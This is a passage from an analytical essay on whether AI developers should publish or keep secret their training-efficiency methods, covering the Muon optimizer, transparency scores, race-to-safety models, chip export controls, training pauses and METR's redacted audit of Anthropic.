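Other companies have changed course in both directions. Mark Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* in July 2024, but Meta was backing away from that strategy by 2026, according to Epoch AI. Baidu had been committed to closed models but opened one after DeepSeek's success with R1. Government policy also matters. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) conclude that the Chinese state has substantially supported open-weight models, but that this support is not guaranteed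 to continue.

### What Google gave away, and what it got back

People who argue against publishing usually cite Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design a year later. By 2023 all eight authors had left Google, several to found AI companies.

When Google published the Transformer in 2017, it could hardly have known how large the architecture's advantage would become. "Attention Is All You Need" describes a translation system whose larger version trained for three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a compute multiplier of 352x to the Transformer, but at a compute budget more than 500 times larger. Because the multiplier grows with compute, an accurate measurement in 2017 would have given a much smaller number.

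Google's researchers had also built on other people's publications. Attention came from a University of Montreal group in 2014, the shortcut connections around each layer from Microsoft in 2015, and layer normalization from the University of Toronto in 2016. Google then benefited from later improvements to its design. Researchers at Zhuiyi, a Chinese company, published rotary position encoding in 2021, and Google used it in its PaLM model the next year.

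Google might not have been able to keep the Transformer secret for long. A month before the Transformer paper, Facebook researchers had published a translation model that also didn't read text one word at a time, though it used a different mechanism. Google probably lost some of its lead by publishing, but we can't know how much because we can't know how soon somebody else would have developed the Transformer.

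### The contest to train a small GPT-2

The clearest example of outsiders improving on published work is a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. In May 2024, the researcher Andrej Karpathy released code that trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a public collection of web text. The model reached a loss of 3.28 in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Keller Jordan, then working independently, started a race to reach the same loss in less time.

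An entry has to average a loss of 3.28 or lower on the same held-out text and beat the previous record on the same hardware. Contestants can't change the stream of training or test tokens, but they can change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and even the number of parameters. Because the loss varies slightly between runs, they have to submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target, with less than a 1 percent probability of getting such results by luck. All code and logs are public, and each contestant starts from the last winner's code.

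| Record | Minutes | Gain over previous row | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | | Karpathy's code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | 1.43x | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | 1.26x | Muon optimizer |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 | 1.64x | Muon refinements, simpler activation function, normalized queries and keys |
| Early November 2024 | 8.2 | 1.85x | Muon's arithmetic shared among chips, newer software, extra shortcuts between layers |
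| Late November 2024 | 5.03 | 1.63x | Longer sequences with windowed attention, lower-precision numbers |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | 1.68x | Extra lookup tables feeding the attention values, 8-bit output layer |
| October 2025 | 2.35 | 1.27x | About twenty small changes |

That is a 19-fold reduction in 17 months, and by early 2026 contestants had cut the record to under two minutes. No single change comes close to explaining the gains, which come from every category of multiplier. Installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0 without any new idea about learning. But most of the improvement up to January 2025 came from learning more from each token. The January record used about 0.73 billion tokens, compared with about 10 billion for Karpathy's code.

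The contest corrects for untuned baselines because anyone who thinks the old optimizer was badly tuned can tune it and take the record. Part of the first gain came from a better learning rate, and a badly chosen one can go uncorrected for years in a paper. Jordan argued in his December 2024 post *Muon* that researchers should demand this kind of competitive test before believing in a new optimizer.

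The contest can't show what works in a large model. The run uses 0.73 billion tokens and takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while training DeepSeek-V3 took about six million times as much compute. Some of the winning tricks may be useful only for training very small models quickly.

### How Muon got into trillion-parameter models

Muon is the contest's most important export. AdamW, the standard optimizer, adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters as one object. An update to a matrix can be written as

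B = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V hold a set of directions, and Σ holds a strength for each one. In practice a few directions tend to be far stronger than the rest, so ordinary updates mostly change those. Muon replaces B with approximately U Vᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength, so rarely used directions are also learned.

Computing U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales B down and applies this formula five times:

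X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (X Xᵀ) X + 2.0315 (X Xᵀ)² X

Each strength s then changes to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Two directions that start with strengths of 1 and 0.1 end up at about 0.70 and 0.71. The formula needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. Muon is closely related to Shampoo, an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2018.

Moonshot tried Muon outside the contest. In February 2025, its paper *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* reported that, for larger models, the method needed weight decay and a rule that adjusts the size of the update to the shape of each matrix. Moonshot then used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 5.7 trillion tokens.

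In July 2025 Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. At that size, the attention scores between queries and keys sometimes grew out of control. Moonshot added a step that shrinks an attention head's query and key matrices whenever its largest score passes 100, and reported that the run finished without a spike in the loss.

It took nine months for Muon to get from a contest entry to a trillion-parameter training run, and Moonshot published the repairs as well as the result. Kimi K2 also used DeepSeek's latent attention. When DeepSeek later trained V4, it used Muon. This is the best available example of a publisher getting something back. DeepSeek gave away an architecture, and its competitor tested at great expense an optimizer that DeepSeek could then adopt. (How much Muon saves in a large model is still in dispute, with careful estimates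 well below the 2x that Moonshot reported.)

Companies that publish little also benefit from what others publish. Jordan joined OpenAI around the time he wrote his post, and a closed company can use Muon without telling anyone. Epoch AI points out that large developers can copy small ones as well as the reverse, especially when the small developers' models are open.

### What the Transparency Index measures

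The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the most systematic record of what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

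Scores fell partly because the researchers replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent the year before, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

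A company's total score is a poor guide to whether it shares its multipliers, because only a handful of the 100 indicators concern them. These include whether the company describes its architecture in detail, releases training code or discloses its compute. Other indicators cover water use, whistleblower protection and government contracts. Anthropic scored 46 and DeepSeek 32, although DeepSeek has published far more about how to build a model.

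Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four indicators about the model itself, which include its size and architecture. Across all companies, training data and training compute were among the least disclosed areas. No newer edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still relies on the 2025 results.

### What secrecy costs research

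The missing compute figures directly harm research on multipliers because outsiders have to guess them, as the MIT group did for 16 large models. Benchmark scores are also hard to check. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a model that seems efficient may just have been trained on more of the answers.

Secrecy also makes several companies pay for the same discovery. Suppose one idea in twenty works and a proper test of each costs $2 million. Testing all twenty costs $40 million. If five companies test the same twenty in secret, they spend $200 million, including $160 million on repeated work. The real sums are probably larger, because Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on them than on final training runs.

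Most of the waste in that example comes from the nineteen ideas that fail. A company that doesn't publish its successes has even less reason to publish its failures. This is why MiniMax's account of its trouble with linear attention was valuable. Competitors could learn which standard tests had missed the damage and check for the same weakness before paying for a large run.

Some repetition is useful, though. A good idea can fail because somebody chose the wrong learning rate, and if that failure were public, others might drop the idea too early. MiniMax itself went back to a form of efficient attention within a year. Five independent tests are better evidence than one, but only if somebody can compare the results, which secrecy prevents.

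University researchers can study only the designs they know about. For years, that mostly meant Meta's Llama. Liang estimated in 2024 that Llama's structure was two generations behind the frontier in training efficiency and inference cost. Even a careful study of how to improve such a model may answer a question that the leading companies have stopped asking. For example, Bian and colleagues' 2025 experiments on dividing parameters between attention and feed-forward layers used dense models, although most large new open models were already mixtures of experts. DeepSeek's papers and weights gave academics designs much closer to current practice, which is probably their greatest benefit to science.

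Defenders of secrecy can reply that the published record isn't very good either. Researchers also publish their successes and leave their failures unpublished, and many of the successes are false. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single code base. Most of the changes didn't meaningfully improve performance, so a company that ignored the literature and relied on its own tests would have missed little.

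This is a strong reason to doubt the claims in papers, but it is a weak argument against publishing them. Narang's group could expose the false gains only because the original researchers had described their methods, and outsiders can't run the same test on methods that are kept private.

Open weights give scientists less than people assume. With weights and an architecture, a university group can measure how fast a model runs, study what its parts do, and train small versions of the design to compare with an older one. But the group can't explain why the full-size model turned out well, because the cause may be the data or a training recipe that the developer kept private.

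Ai2 released the full set of materials behind Olmo 3, so outsiders could study how it was trained. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and that its training included distillation from other models. Epoch AI could therefore treat the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation had contributed. With only the weights, an outsider might have credited the whole saving to a better architecture.

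## Does secrecy slow the race between developers or intensify it?

Publishing a compute multiplier doesn't by itself let small developers catch up with large ones. Suppose one developer has 10 units of compute and another has 1. If someone publishes a 2x multiplier and both adopt it, their effective compute rises to 20 and 2, and the larger developer is still ten times ahead. A private multiplier widens that gap if the larger developer has it and narrows it if the smaller one does.

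| Who has the multiplier | Larger developer | Smaller developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Both (a published 2x) | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Only the larger (a private 2x) | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Only the smaller (a private 3x) | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |

Publication does change how soon the smaller developer can build a model of a given ability. Suppose a model that could help someone make a biological weapon takes 4 units of effective compute, and the smaller developer doubles its compute every year. It will reach 4 units in two years without the published multiplier and in one year with it. A government that worries about how many organizations can build such a model therefore has a reason to dislike publication, even if the order of the race stays the same.

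For a company that wants to stop for safety tests, a lead measured in time matters more than one measured as a ratio. If every developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold lead equals 12 months. If sharing discoveries raises that growth to 20-fold a year, the same lead shrinks to about nine months.

Publishing some multipliers widens the gap in effective compute between developers. When a method's multiplier grows with compute C as C^0.1, as it seems to for mixtures of experts, a developer with ten times the compute of a rival gets a multiplier 1.26 times as large. Publishing that method would raise the ratio of their effective compute from 10 to 12.6.

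### Which gains help poorer developers more?

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. An innovation helps such companies catch up only if it raises their efficiency more than it raises Anthropic's. Epoch AI applies this test to three things a poorer developer can do: invent methods, copy other developers' methods, and train on a stronger model's answers.

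Developers with more compute are probably more likely to invent multipliers, because testing ideas takes compute and some of the best ideas show their value only at large scale. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. On the other hand, a shortage of chips pushes developers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a company with an enormous training run has more to lose if an untested idea fails. A developer with less compute could have a private 3x multiplier, but that isn't the usual case.

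Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, from limited public information within seven months of its release. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. But even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

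Epoch AI considers distillation the strongest reason to think followers can catch up, because a follower can train on the leader's answers and the leader gets no similar benefit in return. Developers have distilled R1 into smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens of its answers. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 percent on a mathematics test, against 97.3 for R1, but only 33.8 percent on hard science questions, against 71.5. How much compute distillation saves therefore depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI guesses, on what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap severalfold but not close it.

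Competitors can't distill a model that hasn't been released, so a leading company may protect its lead better by delaying a release than by keeping one more multiplier secret.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Whether a wide gap is good or bad depends partly on what the leader does with it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

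A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 points after a disaster, and 1 − e points if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then expect about s − Δ points. If it let the leader win, it would expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

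s − Δ > s × (1 − e)

or, rearranged, when s is greater than Δ/e. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

s = Δ / e

up to the maximum of 1. With total rivalry, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. A lead of 0.1 raises it to 90 percent. If enmity were only 0.5, the leader with a lead of 0.3 could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

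These percentages depend on the scale, in which one unit of capability is what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If that gain equaled the effect of ten times as much compute, a 2x lead in effective compute would be 0.3 units and a 1.26x lead would be 0.1. In that case, if a leader's whole advantage was a private 2x multiplier and a leak cut its lead to 1.26x, the chance of disaster would rise from 70 percent to 90 percent. But if dropping every precaution were equivalent to only 2x compute, a 2x lead would be a full unit, and the leader could take every precaution without falling behind. Nobody knows the real figure, so the percentages aren't forecasts, but they show that safety methods that sacrifice less capability can be as useful as a longer lead.

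Adding competitors raises the chance of disaster because the top two teams are then likely to be closer together. With total rivalry and capabilities spread at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, and the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. Publishing multipliers could have this effect by bringing in developers that would otherwise have been too far behind to compete.

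### Secret methods and secret positions

A company can hide how its model works, how good the model is, or both. A leaked method changes how far ahead each company is, whereas a published test score shows rivals where a company stands but doesn't help them build anything. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases to study the effect of knowing where teams stand. The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is random between 0 and the number in the first column, so a higher number means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

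| Range of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks. For example, with two teams and total rivalry, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2. Making everything public is more dangerous than this in some conditions and safer in others, as the bottom row shows.

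Companies that test their own models and sell them to the public can't remain completely ignorant, but they can choose how much to reveal about unreleased models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Under the assumptions in the top three rows, telling a rival exactly how far along you are never helps and often does harm.

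But the model leaves out the reason they gave for doing it. Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Companies can hardly agree on such limits while hiding their positions in the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume every team acts alone, but acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

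A later model gives a less pessimistic result. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues model a race over many rounds in which careless teams move faster but risk losing everything. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the race is short with a large prize, two careful teams do better than two careless ones when the risk is above 33 percent. But competition favors carelessness until the risk reaches 78 percent, so between those figures the race makes both teams worse off. Below 33 percent, two careless teams do better than two careful ones because they gain more from speed than they lose from accidents.

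If sharing a multiplier sped up careful and careless teams equally, it wouldn't move either of those limits, but it could still matter by shortening the race. Han and colleagues find that when the prize is far away and teams earn more from everyday products, teams are too cautious under some conditions, which can't happen in the 2013 model.

### Bostrom's case against full openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the 2013 model, considered publication itself in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that openness about algorithms and source code would probably do more good than harm in the near term, because more people could use good methods and researchers would duplicate less work. He worried about the last stage before AI systems far more capable than people, when openness would narrow the gaps between developers.

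Bostrom gives two ways a close race could make AI less safe. First, some safety work may be possible only after the rest of a system is finished. If that work takes six months and several rivals are only three months behind, a leader that does it will lose its lead, perhaps to a rival that skips it. Second, a safe system may perform worse than an unsafe one, and Bostrom imagines one that runs a hundred times slower. On the scale of the 2013 model, a tenfold lead in compute would then be worth only half a unit, and a leader facing total rivalry could take only half the precautions it needed without losing its lead.

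Bostrom's reasoning depends on openness bringing developers closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, he writes, the main remaining differences are in compute and data. Sharing algorithms narrows the gap if the company with the most compute also has the best secrets. A leader with 10 units of compute and a private 5x multiplier is 50 times ahead of a rival with 1 unit, and publishing the multiplier would reduce that lead to 10 times. But if the rival has the private multiplier, the leader is only 2 times ahead, and publication would increase the lead to 10 times. Since the experiments that lead to new methods also require compute, the company with more of it probably has the better secrets more often, and Bostrom is probably right about the average case, although DeepSeek's latent attention shows that there are exceptions.

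Openness also changes who can win. When everyone has the same algorithms, whoever owns the most computers gains influence, which Bostrom expects to favor existing governments and wealthy companies. But if plenty of compute is already available and only one idea is missing, openness could help a small group by letting it build on everyone else's work instead of having to discover everything itself. A group of 20 might then be about a tenth as likely to win as a group of 200, whereas in a closed world its relative chance would be far smaller.

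Bostrom takes seriously the opposite fear, that secrecy will let a few people capture all the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, arguing that the best protection was for as many people as possible to have AI. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but doubts that many competing systems would keep each other in check, because systems built from shared code and algorithms may have the same hidden flaw.

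He considers openness about safety methods and an organization's goals plausibly good in both the short and long term, so he doesn't recommend secrecy about everything. A company could publish a way of detecting deception in a model while keeping a 2x multiplier to itself, which is close to what Amodei says he wants.

### Do leaders spend a lead on safety?

In the 2013 model, the leader uses as much of its lead as it needs for safety because the lead has no other use. A real company has competing uses for its lead. A developer with a $10 billion training budget and a private 2x multiplier could train its planned model for $5 billion and spend the other $5 billion on testing. But according to Amodei's 2025 essay on DeepSeek, companies in practice put all such savings into training smarter models.

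The argument that secrecy makes the race safer has a serious problem. A private multiplier lets a company be careful, but if its competitors are close or its customers want a better model, it may use the whole gain to move faster. Its rivals then see a bigger jump in ability and may cut their precautions to keep up.

The six months of safety work that Amodei mentioned to Schneider would use a quarter of a two-year lead over China. The behavior of his company, Anthropic, in late 2026 is some evidence that a leader can use part of its lead for safety work. In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that developers had to slow the improvement of their models. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees out of the teams working on pretraining,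 reinforcement learning and inference (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese models.

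Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have switched its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement this public. The staff transfers are harder to explain as a normal pause between training runs, because those teams also look for new multipliers.

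Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that a leading company has more power to pull its competitors toward good safety practices, but that its lead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy of staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disagrees, because Anthropic's example also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI, and the better practices it encourages are still far from good enough. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place. If so, a company needs fewer private multipliers to have that influence than to stay in front.

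### Multipliers and chip controls

Governments can widen a lead without more secrecy by limiting a rival's supply of chips. Amodei argued that American limits on chip sales to China had not failed, and that efficient methods had not made them pointless. Many people had concluded otherwise after DeepSeek released V3 and R1.

Amodei argued that if the cost of a given level of ability falls 4x a year, a Chinese model as good as a year-old American one should cost about a quarter as much to train. He judged DeepSeek's V3 to be worse than the American models by about 2x on the scaling curve, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. DeepSeek also wasn't short of chips by the standards of the time. According to reports he couldn't confirm, it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that the major American companies had only two or three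 times as many.

Amodei then argued that multipliers make chip controls more important, because a country with better methods can do more with every chip it gets. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips. He thought a country could smuggle $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

The ratio example supports him on relative position. If both countries have the same methods and one has ten times the compute, it stays ten times ahead however good those methods become. But the controls can't keep a fixed level of ability out of reach for long. Suppose China were stuck at a tenth of America's present compute. If algorithms improved 4x a year, it could match today's best American models in about 20 months. At 16x a year, it would take 10 months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the delay caused by a given chip shortage,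 even though it makes each chip more valuable.

Chip controls work best when the country imposing them has algorithms at least as good as its rival's. If Chinese developers kept a private 3x multiplier, a tenfold shortage of chips would leave them only 3.3x behind in effective compute. DeepSeek's habit of publishing its best methods helps the United States in this respect, because American companies can apply them to far more chips.

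Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been one of the most prominent critics of the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure, said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent, and argued that they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia has an interest in selling more of its own chips. When Schneider put a similar argument to Amodei, Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but said the years that mattered were 2026 to 2030 at the latest.

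Other critics say that the shortage forced Chinese developers to become efficient. Amodei denied that it was the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. Liang, the company's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, so he at least didn't consider the shortage an advantage. The shortage may have had some of this effect, as Epoch AI's point about risky ideas suggests. But to make up for a tenfold loss of compute, developers would have to find a 10x multiplier and keep it private.

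A better objection is that secrecy may increase rivalry. In the formula s = Δ/e, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 does nothing for safety if enmity also doubles from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, so publishing a multiplier could in principle make a race safer even though it shortens the leader's lead. Amodei hopes to combine the two approaches. His plan from the autumn of 2026 calls for cooperating with China on AI safety while keeping the chip controls. His second essay supports three bills in the US Congress (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), which Mowshowitz also favors.

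On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls, covering 23 AI technologies rather than chips, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Some of the technologies relate to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

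Under the exemption, the controls wouldn't apply to latent attention, because it is in a published paper. A Chinese company that had kept a similar and equally valuable design secret might need a license to use it with a foreign partner. A developer planning to work abroad would then have one more reason to publish early. It is less clear how the controls would treat a new method just before its first publication, because it isn't public yet.

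### What happens when large training runs stop but research continues?

Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining, while its research continued. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they improve by about 1.23x in six weeks. A run that would have taken 13 weeks could then reach the same result in about 10.6, so the model would arrive less than four weeks late instead of six. The company could instead train for the full 13 weeks and get a stronger model than planned.

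The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the six-week delay would postpone later, more dangerous systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. In that model, the arrival of dangerous abilities depends on how fast AI research advances, which one late training run hardly changes. This is a good argument against counting the six weeks as a six-week slowdown, but a weaker one against the delay itself. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the AI model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

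A longer pause of the same kind could end in a jump in effective compute. If large runs stopped for a year while algorithms improved sixfold and a company's compute grew fourfold, the first run after the pause could use 24 times the effective compute of the last run before it. Safety researchers would have gained a year but lost the chance to test their methods on intermediate models.

The jump would probably be smaller than 24x, because some multipliers are hard to find without large runs. Davidson gives a made-up example in which a mixture of experts saves 1.1x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4x at 10²⁵. A company limited to small experiments might discard such a method. If half of the sixfold yearly gain, on a log scale, depended on large runs, research during the pause would yield about 2.4x, and the jump would be about 10x.

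Limits on training compute would also make secrets more valuable. Suppose a treaty capped every developer's largest run at 1 unit of compute. The developer with 10 units could no longer use them to stay ahead. One with a private 3x multiplier would have three times the effective compute of everyone else, and the others couldn't catch up by buying more chips. A limit on loss, like the one Pachocki proposed, avoids this because it counts a pretraining multiplier the same as extra chips. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so companies could still compete with secret reinforcement learning methods.

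Some proposals therefore aim at research itself. Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next ones. Lifland estimates that if companies did this for every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in place throughout. These figures are medians from very wide ranges.

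In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. The cap covers experiments on algorithms and data as well as large training runs. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute this way. Under Tadepalli's formula, cutting that to 15 percent would slow software progress to about 52 percent of its previous pace if the number of researchers stayed the same. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by about a year.

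They don't think a year would be enough, and they want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable. Lifland thinks making such systems safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he favors pausing AI research soon and using the pause to seek an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If they are all roughly right about the size of the lead, a few more private multipliers won't settle the disagreement, since a 2x multiplier is worth about five months against a rival that improves sixfold a year.

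A cap on research is also harder to enforce than a cap on large runs. An experiment that finds a new multiplier may use a few hundred chips for a few days, and its records may look much like those of a safety experiment. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and let an independent auditor check the totals.

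## Can outsiders check developers without exposing their multipliers?

An auditor who sorts a company's experiments by purpose learns what the company is trying to discover, which its rivals would also like to know. A company that lets an auditor in will therefore want some control over what the auditor makes public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of the most ambitious arrangement of this kind so far, and Anthropic used its control heavily.

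### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

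*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place models the company never released on the same timeline as those it sold.

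METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR said that a speedup of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it.

The public part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its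 models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public evidence is therefore much stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and this finding matters most for judging Anthropic's multipliers. In Epoch AI's model, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the pace of capability growth squares the yearly growth factor of effective compute. Suppose a company's training compute grows 2x a year and its algorithms improve 5x, for a total of 10x. Doubling the pace raises the total to 100x, so if compute still grows 2x, the algorithms must improve 50x a year. These numbers are invented, and benchmark scores also rise when a developer trains for the benchmarks. But an outsider can evidently infer something about the combined size of a company's multipliers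 without learning any individual one.

METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the training run, and the idea may not work.

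### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

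METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR objected that readers now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the secret. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers know METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but they can't examine its reasons.

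Anthropic's reason is plausible for much of the material. Rivals who saw a chart of loss against compute before and after each recent change would learn which kinds of multiplier are worth looking for, even if the chart named none of them.

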